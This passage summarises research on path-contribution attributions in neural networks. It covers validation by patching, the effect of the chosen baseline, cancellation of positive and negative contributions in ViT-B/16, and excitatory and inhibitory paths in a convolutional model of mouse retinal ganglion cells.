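The researchers also compared the path contributions with real interventions. They patched each of the selected neuron's 100 strongest paths while setting random groups of other first-layer neurons to their baseline values, using 3,001 such settings. The contributions closely followed the patching effects. Patching all the positive paths together, or all the negative ones, changed the output by about as much as their contributions predicted. This is good evidence that the contributions have causal meaning, though it comes from one neuron in a small network.

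The results depend partly on the baseline. Replacing the black baseline image with a grey, white or average one preserved the strong cancellation and generally more than 80 percent of the top-ranked paths, but changed the neuron's net contribution somewhat. On a few images, almost every path changed sign because the neuron's activation was higher than at one baseline and lower than at the other.

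Path contributions also cancelled in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The researchers chose two blocks and grouped the paths by whether they passed through an attention head or bypassed the heads in each. For the first and fifth blocks, the paths through a head in both had positive and negative contributions of similar size, so their net effect was small. The balance between positive and negative contributions varied between images of the same class.

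### A model of the mouse retina

The retina is a test case in which inhibition has a known biological role. Liu and colleagues studied a convolutional network trained to predict the firing rates of 36 mouse ganglion cells in response to natural movies. Ganglion cells are the neurons that send signals from the eye to the brain. The network has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, so grouping its neurons by channel gives 16 × 16 = 256 paths to each ganglion cell.

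For one cell at a moment of peak firing, the researchers compared the paths with the cell's receptive field, defined here as the gradient of the firing rate with respect to the movie. The sum of just three of the 256 paths had a correlation of 0.95 with the receptive field. The strongest inhibitory paths led to the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones, an overlap that scores for single channels would not show. The inhibitory paths became active as excitation peaked, which suggests that inhibition shapes the burst of firing instead of constantly suppressing the cell.

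Across all 36 cells, the total size of the contributions was typically 6.2 times the net output, and inhibition supplied 45 percent of the total. The leading sets of paths were more similar between two cells that respond to increases in light than between a cell that responds to increases and one that responds to decreases. A second network trained from different starting weights gave nearly the same results for the cell studied in detail.

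These results describe the model more directly than the retina. The model's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. Path contributions can suggest which cell types inhibit one another, but confirming this would require experiments on the retina.
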